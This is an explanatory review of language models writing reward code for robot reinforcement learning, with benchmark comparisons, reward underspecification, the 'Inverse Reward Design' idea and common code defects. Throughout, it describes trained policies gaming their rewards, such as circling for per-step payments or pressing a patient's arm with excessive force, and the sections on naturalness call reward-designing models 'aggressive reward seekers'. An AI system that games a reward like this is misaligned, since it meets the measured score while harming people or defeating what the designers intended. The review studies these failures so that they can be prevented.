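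As in the kettle example, generated rewards improve most on human rewards that are weak. A search with a small model can do clearly worse than a good human reward. The results also favour tree search, but they come from the paper that introduced RF-Agent, and REvolve had to be adapted to tasks it was not designed for. A search on one two-handed task took about 40 hours on four graphics processors.

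Gao and colleagues also checked whether the models were relying on rewards from their training data. They invented two tasks for the ant, lying down on its back and running to a checkpoint and back. RF-Agent's rewards led to success rates of 73% on the first task and 82% on the second, compared with 64% and 52% for Eureka's rewards and 12% and 5% for the sparse reward.

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the repeated rounds altogether in *Causal Reward World Models*. They argue that language models often include reward terms that sound relevant but don't help, and that each search has to rediscover this. Their system learns in advance which terms matter. On 14 of the two-handed tasks, the researchers varied the weights of many reward terms, trained policies under each combination and recorded the resulting fitness score. The system uses these data to estimate a graph of which terms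 affect success. The prompt for a new task includes this graph and an instruction to leave out any term that has no path to the score.

On the six remaining two-handed tasks, policies trained with this system's rewards had an average success rate of 85% without any revision of the rewards. They succeeded 87% of the time at lifting a pot with both hands and 92% of the time at a throwing task, both higher than Eureka's rates after several rounds of revision. When the language model guessed the graph from the task description instead of using the learned one, the average fell to 9%.

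The method needs training on each new task, although Yang and colleagues call it "zero-shot". The model still writes 16 candidate reward functions, and the evaluation trains policies on them. It saves time by skipping the later rounds, each of which took about an hour on eight graphics processors. Running the 14 tasks used to build the graph also takes substantial computation, which is only worthwhile over many new tasks. The six test tasks use the same hands and simulator as those 14. However, a version built on all 20 tasks transferred to single robot arms in another simulator, with success rates of 64% for picking up a cube, 80% for turning a tap and 89% for opening a cabinet door.

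### From simulation to real robots

The results so far all come from simulators. A simulated hand can have exact readings of an object's position, and its friction, weights and motor strengths never quite match those of a real hand. A policy that depends on such details may fail on the physical robot.

DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka, was designed to close this gap. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the method begins with a Eureka search, with a request for stable, smooth motion added to the prompt. It then tests the resulting policy in simulation under different values of each physical parameter, such as friction, to find the range in which the policy still succeeds. The language model uses these ranges to write settings for domain randomisation, a standard technique that varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy learns to cope with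 different conditions. The researchers train new policies under these settings and compare them on the real robot.

DrEureka adds two things that Eureka's benchmark results lack. It includes a request for smooth motion, a requirement the simulated fitness may leave out. A jerky motion can succeed in simulation but damage a real machine. The final choice between policies also depends on physical trials, which can't be run by the thousand on a graphics processor as simulated trials can.

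The real-robot experiment by Yang and colleagues was more limited and tested how often a generated reward gave a successful attempt a higher average reward than a failed one. People remotely controlled a two-armed robot to pick up a cube, lift a pot and open scissors. For each task, the researchers recorded 25 successes and 25 failures, which gives 625 pairs of one success and one failure. Rewards written with the causal graph ranked 94.5% to 99.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 48% to 63% for rewards written without it and 50% for guessing.

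This is good evidence that the rewards can recognise success in real recordings, but no policy trained on these rewards controlled the robot. Reinforcement learning also explores behaviour that no human operator would produce, and a reward that ranks human attempts correctly may still score such behaviour highly.

### Six methods at equal budgets

Each of these papers compares its own method with older ones, using its own choice of tasks, model and budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, runs published methods inside one shared program, BIRD. It compared six of them: Eureka, REvolve's automated version, RF-Agent, CARD, RDA and R\*, an extension of Eureka that moves components between stored rewards and refits their numbers. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's searches, which trained four each.

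The 21 tasks cover robot arms, simple simulated bodies, care robots and humanoids. REvolve did best overall but came second to RDA on the humanoid tasks. Otherwise, no method was consistently and clearly better than another. CARD used about a tenth of the training and did worse, but by less than that difference would suggest.

None of the study's tasks involves a dexterous hand, so its results do not directly contradict RF-Agent's lead on the two-handed benchmark. The study also had a budget of only 40 policies, far below RF-Agent's 512 candidates on that benchmark, and a tree search may need a large budget before its memory of earlier attempts becomes useful. Still, a method's advantage in its own paper is weak evidence that it will do better elsewhere.

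Of the 30 design choices that the study added to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks, these are the four that clearly helped:

- taking the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- summarising the feedback before showing it to the model
- using task success as the fitness
- showing the model its last four turns.

The first of these resembles Eureka's rule of counting the best checkpoint, but it needs only the candidate's own reward, so it works without access to the fitness. Feedback on individual reward components, which seemed very valuable in Eureka's ablation, was not among the four. The two findings are compatible because the tasks and models differ. The newer study also added the feedback to methods that lacked it, while Eureka's ablation removed it from a system built around it. With nine tasks, many of the other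 effects are too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit.

Combining simple choices worked better than any of the published methods. The researchers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. The final configuration, ERA-U, makes five changes to RDA. The language model describes its design idea before writing the code, and the policy comes from the checkpoint that scores highest on its own reward function. The VLM judge gives finer scores and receives the robot's numerical state along with the images. The search keeps its current best reward function until a new one beats it. On the four development tasks, ERA-U's success rate was 0.21 higher than RDA's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32.

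A second version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking candidates by the reference reward instead of the VLM's judgment. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second in a ranking pooled over all 21 tasks, and the order held without the development tasks. Older methods still had the highest average on seven tasks. The researchers expect further search to surpass both versions by a wide margin, and present them mainly as evidence that a short search over simple choices can achieve a lot. The ranking is based only on benchmark scores, and people who watched the highest-scoring humanoid policies judged their movements unnatural.

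## What a task description leaves out

A robot can score well and still move strangely, because neither the score nor the task description specifies how it should move. A description is underspecified if many reward functions fit it but lead to different behaviour.

Even in a small problem, a description can fit many reward functions. In a game devised for *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), one player described to a partner the flights they wanted. A hidden reward function defined the first player's preferences. It consisted of eight numbers, each with five possible values from −1 to 1, so there were 5⁸ = 390,625 possible functions. The request "one stop that is short" concerns perhaps two of the eight numbers. Even if it settled both exactly, 5⁶ = 15,625 functions would still fit.

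For most real tasks, nobody has a complete list of what matters. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) suggest that a drive might be judged on progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these differently. A reward function gives no weight to anything it doesn't measure, so training can sacrifice a missing item for a tiny gain in a measured one.

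### "Scratch the patient's itch"

This description gives an action and a place. A carer would also need to know how hard to press, how fast to move and when to stop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* takes its care-robot tasks from the Assistax benchmark, whose reference reward covers some of these points. The benchmark score, which the paper defines itself, covers fewer of them.

| | Description | Reference reward | Benchmark score |
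|---|---|---|---|
| Tool at the itch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact force | No | Yes | Yes |
| Speed and angle of the tool | No | Yes | No |
| Effort of the motors | No | Yes | No |
| Route past the patient's face and body | No | No | No |
| When to stop | No | No | No |

A language model writing a reward for this task isn't given the reference reward, so it has to guess which of these things matter and how much.

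Including a requirement in the reward does not guarantee that the policy will meet it either. The scratching policy that pressed with more than 3 kilonewtons scored well on a reference reward that has terms for contact force. The reward is summed over the 1,000 steps of an attempt, so one violent press may affect only a small part of the total. Gentle scratching afterwards can offset the lost reward, but it does not undo the harm to the patient. The same policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward for human preferences.

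### Two raters and 257 clips

The study also tested how closely benchmark scores follow human judgment. Two of its authors watched 257 clips from 22 tasks, with each clip showing one attempt by a trained policy. They used five-point scales to rate completion (whether the robot did the task) and, on most tasks, naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected). The clips came in random order without the name of the method, but the raters knew the purpose of the study.

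The table compares completion ratings with benchmark scores, both rescaled from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the clips are in the same order on both measures, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Simple bodies (Gym MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
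| Care robots (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| Humanoids (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The two low correlations have different causes. On the care tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, since the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot. On the humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, the raters were much harsher. The reference reward is based on whether the body is upright and moving forward, and the raters often didn't consider the result walking. Most humanoid clips also got ratings near the bottom of the scale, which left little variation for measuring a correlation.

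Many of the 67 humanoid policies had not learned much, so the successful ones are more informative. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. These humanoids flailed their limbs as they moved. Across all the humanoid clips, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence.

To rule out the training algorithm as the cause of the odd solutions, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. For walking, that reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. None of these terms requires the robot to take steps or to face the way it is going. People wrote this reward, so the gap between the task description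 and what the reward measures exists even without a language model.

The study had only two raters, and they weren't impartial because both were also its authors. On clips that both had seen, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. They were also less sure about naturalness outside the humanoid tasks, with high confidence in 60% of their ratings for robot arms and 47% for care robots. Across all tasks, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings (15%) also had very low naturalness ratings. The humanoid result doesn't depend on fine distinctions, since most people would probably agree that hopping backwards isn't walking. However, it is weak evidence of how often generated rewards produce unnatural behaviour on other tasks.

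Whether naturalness should count is also debatable. Knox and colleagues repeat the standard textbook advice that a reward should measure outcomes, not prescribe how to achieve them. The force on a patient's arm is an outcome, but a gait matters mostly because of outcomes that nobody measured, such as falls, worn joints or frightened bystanders. A robot arm that moves oddly but damages nothing may be acceptable.

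### Whether better models will fill the gaps

A person who scratches someone's itch doesn't need to be told not to injure them. Language models have absorbed a lot of this common sense from text, and they already add reward terms that the task description doesn't mention. GPT-4 wrote a posture term and later an energy penalty for a humanoid whose fitness measure was only speed. If this ability grows with the model, rewards will improve even if descriptions stay short.

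*ROSETTA*, a system presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, relies on the same ability. Its models first work out what a person's loosely worded preference refers to, then write a reward in stages. Papernotes' summary, also titled *ROSETTA*, reports an 87% success rate and 86% human satisfaction across 116 preferences. These results are encouraging for preferences people expressed, but less informative about those they never thought to mention.

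*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers the opposite hypothesis, that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as these methods get stronger unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. It describes reward-designing language models as aggressive reward seekers.

The hypothesis can hold even if the model has good common sense. Suppose it writes sixteen rewards for running, and five produce a steady but slightly slower gait. If the fitness is speed, the search discards those five. A stronger model may write more rewards that produce a steady gait, but it may also write one that produces a faster, wilder gait, which the search would select.

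The optimistic argument is about the rewards the model writes, while the pessimistic one is mainly about which of them the search keeps. No one has tested either argument directly. The study used a single model to write every reward, so it can't show what happens as models improve. Ma and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in Eureka, but only on fitness.

A decisive experiment would vary the model and the length of the search separately. Outside raters would judge the resulting policies without knowing their scores, and sensors would record quantities that video doesn't show, such as force. If common sense is enough, better models should produce more natural behavior, and a longer search shouldn't undo the gain. The study's hypothesis predicts that as the search gets longer, scores will keep rising while naturalness stalls or falls. The experiment should also compare each winning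 reward with a randomly chosen one from the same round. Since the same model wrote both, any difference in naturalness would come from selection.

### Correcting the reward in words

People often notice what they left out of a task description once they see a robot do the wrong thing. Ma and colleagues relied on this to teach a simulated humanoid to run. They changed Eureka so that the model wrote only one reward function per round, and a person's comments replaced the automatic report on training.

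After one round, the person wrote that the robot moved like a duck, with alternating legs but a very low torso. The model doubled the weight on an upright torso, set the reward to −1 whenever the torso was lower than 1 metre, and added a reward for height. The next policy hopped on one foot, possibly because the term meant to reward alternating legs measured only the difference between two joint positions at each moment, so a fixed pose could earn that reward too.

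To correct the hopping, the model added penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation. It also removed the penalty for a low torso and the reward for height. The person noticed the missing penalty and asked for it back. The model restored it but not the height reward. The researchers kept the feedback colloquial so that it wouldn't require expertise, but asking for the penalty back depended on comparing two versions of the code or of the model's summary of it.

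Twenty students who weren't involved in the research then watched two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best automatically selected reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, which ran more steadily but a little slower and had the lower fitness. The comparison covers only one pair of policies, so it can't show how reliable the method is.

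People who comment on Text2Reward's results see a video and the learning curve, but not the code. In one example, the instruction was to make a four-legged "ant" robot lie down, but it didn't specify whether on its back or its belly. After seeing the result, the user wrote that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next reward produced the intended pose.

Human feedback can also help when the robot fails to learn. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the prompt for the first reward included an expert example. Rewards written without an example improved less, so feedback depends on a reasonable first draft. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves, and people who know less about robots might describe failures less usefully.

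In both systems, a person can find an omission only after a policy has trained under the faulty reward, and only if the effect is visible. Someone watching a video can easily point out a duck walk but may see no sign of excessive force.

A person can also say in advance how the task should be done. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a programmer supplies the reward for the task, and the language model writes an additional reward for the user's preferences. One version of this additional reward takes the previous and current subtasks, so it can express a preference about the order of subtasks. Keeping the two rewards separate prevents the preference from being overlooked in the task description, but users still have to think of the preference.

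### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the designer has left something out. It proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target on a map of dirt and grass. The designer rewards reaching the target, slightly rewards dirt and penalises grass. Later the robot comes to a map that also contains lava, which the designer never considered. If the robot takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

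Let R be the written reward and T a possible true reward. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

P(R | T) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the average amount of true reward T that the robot would collect on the training map if it followed R. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. With a large β, the robot assumes that R was close to the best choice. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

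P(T | R) ∝ P(R | T) × P(T).

Two versions of T that differ only in the value of lava give the same V for any R, because the training map has no lava. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava's value, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

The robot also has to act on its uncertainty. Suppose it considers −1, 0 and 1 equally plausible values for a lava square. The average is 0, so a robot that plans with the average would treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst plausible value at each step, here −1, which makes a detour worthwhile.

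In the simulations, the robot avoided lava much more often than a robot that took the reward literally. It did so even when it had only raw sensor readings and no separate signal for lava. It did less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

This caution makes the robot avoid even unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can compute, and that designers make one simple kind of error. It also requires solving a planning problem many times, which is hard when the robot is a hand with dozens of joints.

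Eureka searches automatically for reward code and keeps a reward when the policy trained on it scores high on a fitness measure, so the winning code is mainly evidence about that measure. A robot would instead have to interpret what the person contributed, which is the task description and the choice of fitness measure.

Some recent work interprets the person's words directly. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person gives a robot arm a short instruction such as "Stay away" and demonstrates the movement. GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends away from the table, the model can infer that the person meant "Stay away from the table". This works only if the demonstration happens to reveal the missing detail. According to MIT AeroAstro, the full method needs nearly five times less demonstration data.

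### Asking before writing

A model could also ask the person what they want before it writes any code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes 14 published methods for designing rewards, and none starts this way. In the methods that involve people, they respond to behaviour that an earlier reward produced.

Research on clarifying questions has developed in neighbouring areas. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026), by Sihan Ge and colleagues, tests whether a language model asks questions when it needs to before turning a business request into a mathematical optimisation problem. A missing objective or constraint can change the answer, much as a missing reward term changes a policy. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) trains agents to ask questions while they carry out a task. It rewards relevant questions only up to the number the task requires.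 If a task requires three, the first three relevant questions each add a third of a point and further ones add nothing, so the agent has no reason to keep asking.

A task description leaves so much open that it is hard to choose the right question to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses demonstrations to narrow the choice. If a cup stays at the same height in every demonstration but its distance from a laptop varies widely, the height is probably well specified and the distance isn't. The robot explains in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, these requests recovered the intended reward better than random ones did. The method learns a reward from demonstrations and doesn't write reward code.

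A system like Eureka could apply a similar test to its sixteen candidate rewards. If half of them penalise fast movement and half don't, speed would be worth asking about. But if none of them includes contact force, comparing them won't reveal the omission. Knox and colleagues recommend a check that could catch this kind of omission. The designer takes two attempts that people clearly rank in one order, such as a gentle scratch and a violent press, and checks that the reward scores them in the same order. This requires no training, but it catches the omission only if someone thinks to include an attempt like the violent press.

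## Recurring defects in generated reward code

A reward function can cover the right things and still handle them badly. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined rewards that a language model had written for small puzzle games and found a few recurring mistakes: rewards for every step, misread interfaces and, more rarely, terms too weak to matter. Research on robots has also found terms that sound relevant but don't help, and terms whose sizes are poorly matched. The table gives a simplified line of code for each defect.

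| Defect | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for every step | `if action == 2: reward += 0.02` | Walking for ever earns more than finishing |
| Misread interface | `if action == 0: reward += 0.05  # move up` | Action 0 is a left turn, so the agent learns to spin |
| Term too weak | `if picked_up_key: reward += 0.001` | The bonus disappears in the noise |
| Term that doesn't cause success | `reward += pot_upward_speed` | The policy learns nothing useful |
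| Mismatched scales | `reward = -distance + 10 * touching` | The bonus hides differences in distance |

### Payments for every step

In the puzzle game DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and get to a green goal square. One generated reward added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent trained on it walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of attempts.

The arithmetic explains why. According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the game's own reward is 0 for failure and

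1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

for success. On the 8×8 grid the limit is 640 steps, and *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) works out that a direct route of 18 steps earns 0.975. Wang and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so walking forward for ever is worth

0.02 + 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.99² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0.

The step limit hardly matters, since the first 640 steps already contribute 1.997.

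If the agent moves forward all the way and reaches the goal at step 50, the step rewards add up to 0.79. The goal reward is 0.93, which discounting reduces to 0.56. The total is 1.35, well below 2.0.

An agent that finishes in 18 steps gets even less, about 1.14. The agent therefore gets more reward for succeeding slowly than quickly, and the most for walking without ever finishing. Turning adds no reward, so an agent that walks in circles gets less than 2.0, but it still gets more than 1.35 if over about two-thirds of its steps are forward. If the code checks only which action the agent chose, the agent can also get 0.02 each time it pushes against a wall. Finishing at step 50 would become the better choice only if the reward per forward step fell below about 0.009.

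The usual repair is to pay for a milestone once. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the reward function can store notes in a dictionary called `state`, which lasts until the end of the attempt:

```python
if carrying_key and not state.get("had_key"):
    reward += 0.2
    state["had_key"] = True
```

The defect can also appear alongside correct code. One first draft gave one-time rewards of 0.2 for getting the key and 0.25 for opening the door, but it also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. In a short trial, 29% of attempts succeeded. In its first revision, the model removed the reward for holding the key and added a bonus for getting further across the grid, and 67% of attempts succeeded in the next trial. After two more revisions and a much longer training run, the success rate was 99%.

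### Misread interfaces

The environment determines what the numbers and variables in a reward function mean. In DoorKey, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. A model that treats these numbers as compass directions will write code that rewards turning where it should reward movement. The code may also use variables that don't exist.

Wang and colleagues found such errors when the prompt described the interface only briefly. When the prompt listed every action and variable, all the rewards used in training passed an automatic check for undocumented variables and invalid action numbers. This check can't catch every misreading. Code that wrongly treats action 0 as "up" would still pass, because 0 is a valid action number.

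The environment also supplied short text descriptions of events, and some generated code searched them for phrases such as "opened door". Removing these descriptions raised the success rate on KeyCorridor, a harder game, from 55% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the text had led the model to write overly specific rules, but the five runs with descriptions varied so much that chance could explain much of the difference.

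Some misreadings make the code crash. With GPT-4 on twelve robot-arm tasks, Sun and colleagues measured how often each method's reward code failed to run:

| Method | Code that failed to run |
|---|---|
| Text2Reward | 48% |
| Eureka | 17% |
| CARD | 12% |
| Language to Rewards | 6% |

Language to Rewards did best because its model only sets numbers for ready-made terms. Text2Reward's code often used undefined variables or ignored the required template. The Text2Reward paper reported an error rate of only 10% before any repairs, so the rate depends heavily on the setup. In more recent tests by Wang and colleagues, the validator rejected no code from Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 5. It accepted 80 attempts from DeepSeek V4 Pro and rejected 29, mostly because it could not find the function or the code imported a forbidden library.

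Crashes waste the least compute of any defect because they show up before training starts. CARD discards code that crashes and asks for a new version. Sun and colleagues preferred this to sending back the error message because a model that repairs an error may also change the logic of the reward.

### Terms too weak to guide

An untrained agent in DoorKey sometimes picks up the key by accident. A bonus for picking it up should make the agent do so more often, but a bonus of 0.001 changes the return so little that random variation between attempts hides the difference. In their prompt, Wang and colleagues warn that even 0.1 may be too small.

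Shaping that is too weak was less common than the other defects and hard to identify, because low reward together with low success can also mean that training was too short or that the task is too hard for the algorithm. In a game where the agent also has to move a ball out of the way before using the key, every reward tested, including a hand-written one, led to success in less than 1% of attempts.

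A term can also do nothing. For a task where a robot arm unlocks a door, CARD's first reward contained an orientation term that the model had named but never implemented. The first revision replaced it with a rotation term, which had no effect on success. The second revision replaced the rotation term with a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose considerably.

### Terms that sound relevant

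Yang and colleagues describe two reward terms that a language model might plausibly choose for a pair of robot hands. For lifting a pot, the model rewarded the pot's upward speed, which fluctuates rapidly while the fingers touch the pot and is a poor predictor of whether the lift will succeed. Reward and success both stayed near zero during training. For opening a pair of scissors, the model rewarded the policy for having the scissors open. The policy held them slightly open and kept collecting reward without completing the task.

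The researchers attribute both failures to reward terms that are associated with success but don't cause it. This explains the pot failure better than the scissors failure, because opening the scissors is the task itself. The scissors reward fails because a partial opening earns reward at every step, much as walking does in DoorKey.

On 20 two-handed tasks, 21.2% of Eureka's reward functions led to no learning, and 10.4% led to high reward without success. The figures for URDP, a later search method, were 12.6% and 4.7%. A search that ranks reward functions by success rate will usually discard these candidates, but only after a training run with each one.

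As a remedy, Yang and colleagues use causal pruning, in which they instruct the model to leave out any reward term that has no path to the benchmark score in their causal graph. Each link also has a strength between 0 and 1, which helps the model choose weights for the remaining terms.

The result depends on a correct graph. For a ball-catching task, the first version wrongly linked the ball's speed to the score and left out a penalty for hard impacts. The method corrects such errors using step-by-step recordings from simulation. Removing any one of the three main parts of the graph-learning procedure lowered average success on the six test tasks from 85% to between 35% and 38%.

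Pruning also evaluates every term by its effect on the score, so it can delete terms that protect something the score doesn't measure. For example, if pressing hard on a patient's arm succeeds as often as pressing gently, a penalty for force doesn't affect the score, and the model is prompted to remove it.

### Mismatched scales

Even a reward made of sensible terms can fail if their sizes don't match. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, give the example of pushing an object to a target:

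reward = −d + b while the robot touches the object, and −d otherwise.

Here d is the object's distance from the target and b is a bonus for contact. In a simplified test, the agent was always attached to the object, so it received the bonus at every step. Policies trained with b = 1 did much better than those trained with b = 10.

If d ranges from 0 to 1, the reward ranges from 0 to 1 in the first case and from 9 to 10 in the second. The difference between being at the target and being far away is 1 in both cases, but in the second the learner has to detect it within a much larger number. In attempts of fixed length, adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the harm comes from slower learning. If attempts ended on success, the constant would also reward the agent for not finishing.

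To prevent this, Turcato and colleagues add a very large reward for success:

final reward = 10 × T × max(sum of the bonuses, 1),

where T is the maximum number of steps. In DoorKey, with T = 640 and a bonus of 0.02, this would be 6,400. Discounted over 50 steps it is still worth about 3,870, far more than the 2.0 from endless walking. The agent must still find the goal before the large reward has any influence. GPT-4 also writes the test that decides when the task is solved, so a mistake in that test would carry the same enormous reward.

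### Giving the model a diagnosis

Wang and colleagues tested whether telling a model about these defects helps it fix them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward, and a policy was trained on it for a trial run of 500 attempts. Fixed rules then compared the average reward with the success rate. They triggered a warning about possible reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 with success below 20%, and about weak shaping if the average reward was below 0.1 with success below 10%.

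The model revised the reward after receiving its own code, the results, any warnings and a short list of mistakes to avoid. After up to three trials, a new policy trained on the final version for 3,000 attempts. The researchers repeated the process ten times per task and measured success over the last 100 attempts.

| Task | Game's reward only | One-shot | With diagnosis | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
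| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

"One-shot" means the model wrote the reward once, with a basic prompt. In KeyCorridor, the agent has to pick up a particular object (Farama Foundation, *Key Corridor*). The process with diagnosis had its largest gains on KeyCorridor and DoorKey. On LavaGap and FourRooms, the game's own reward worked better than anything the model added.

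The one-shot results on DoorKey had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. To find out why, the researchers trained policies on five generated rewards with five random seeds each. Differences between the rewards accounted for 96% of the variation (95% interval 66% to 100%), so poor results on this task usually came from poor reward code rather than unlucky training runs. On KeyCorridor the share was 50% (interval 0% to 90%).

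### What made the difference

The process with diagnosis uses up to 4,500 training attempts in total, compared with 3,000 for the one-shot rewards. The extra training doesn't explain the gains. When also given 4,500 attempts, the one-shot rewards reached 57.9% on DoorKey and 54.8% on KeyCorridor.

The researchers next removed parts of the feedback:

| What the model received for revision | DoorKey, 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
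|---|---|---|
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Results and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list is the same in every round and contains nothing specific to the current reward. It includes an instruction not to add bonuses for every step, an explanation of the action numbers, and a warning that small bonuses may be too weak. Yet using it recovered much of the gain, especially on KeyCorridor. The specific warnings may have added something, but with ten runs each, the remaining differences of 10 and 16 points could be due to chance.

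If a general list does most of the work, the model might as well have it before writing the first draft. Wang and colleagues tested this with a prompt that contained the same advice and a full description of the interface. They compared first drafts with revised versions of the same drafts:

| Model | Task | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
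| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey, 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey, 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest evidence for revision comes from Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where four of the ten runs improved and the other six stayed the same. Ten runs per comparison could easily be too few to detect a moderate benefit. Still, improving the prompt takes almost no effort, and it raised Haiku's first drafts on DoorKey from 58.3% to 79.2%, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

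Choosing the best of several rewards also worked well. Haiku wrote three rewards independently with the basic prompt, and the researchers kept the one that did best in short trials. Success reached 92.3% on DoorKey and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, neither significantly different from the result of revision with diagnosis.

### False alarms

The rule for detecting reward hacking uses only the average reward and the success rate. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door but hasn't yet learned to reach the goal. It has a high reward and no successes, so the rule flags it as reward hacking even though it is making good progress.

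When Wang and colleagues switched this rule off, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, which they took as a sign of false alarms. This evidence is weak because it comes from three runs, and switching off another rule that could never trigger in such short trials changed the same figure from 71% to 18%.

The false alarms on two simulated running robots are much clearer. These tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the average reward could be around 2,000. The rule therefore gave a warning in every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms. On the one-legged robot, the revised rewards led to an average return of 525, while the standard reward reached 882 with the same amount of training. A version that used trends in the return avoided these warnings but still did no better than one-shot rewards.

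### Potential-based shaping

Diagnosis looks for defects after the model has written the code. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, rules out one class of defect in advance. The designer gives each state a score Φ, called its potential, and the shaping term rewards changes in that score:

F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state).

The 2018 cube reward has nearly this form. Its potential is minus the angle to the target, and it leaves out the discount factor.

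When the discounted payments are added up over an attempt of T steps, everything in the middle cancels:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the designer sets the potential Φ to zero whenever an attempt ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(first state) for every policy. In DoorKey, the total reward would then be −Φ(first state) for walking endlessly and 0.56 − Φ(first state) for reaching the goal at step 50, so reaching the goal is better by 0.56 whatever the values of Φ. A reward of 0.02 per step can't be written in this form, because its total keeps growing as the agent walks.

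Eureka, Text2Reward, and Wang and colleagues' system do not require this form. A milestone bonus given only once can't accumulate, but it can still give a longer route through the milestone a higher return than a direct one.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes using a language model's judgments as the potential, Φ. The model divides the task into subgoals, such as getting the key. At every step it rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal, and the system multiplies the rating by a constant to get Φ. The paper argues that wrong ratings may slow learning but can't change which policies are best. In a test problem with three states, the best policy stayed the same under four potentials, including one whose values were 10 to 20 times the size of the reward.

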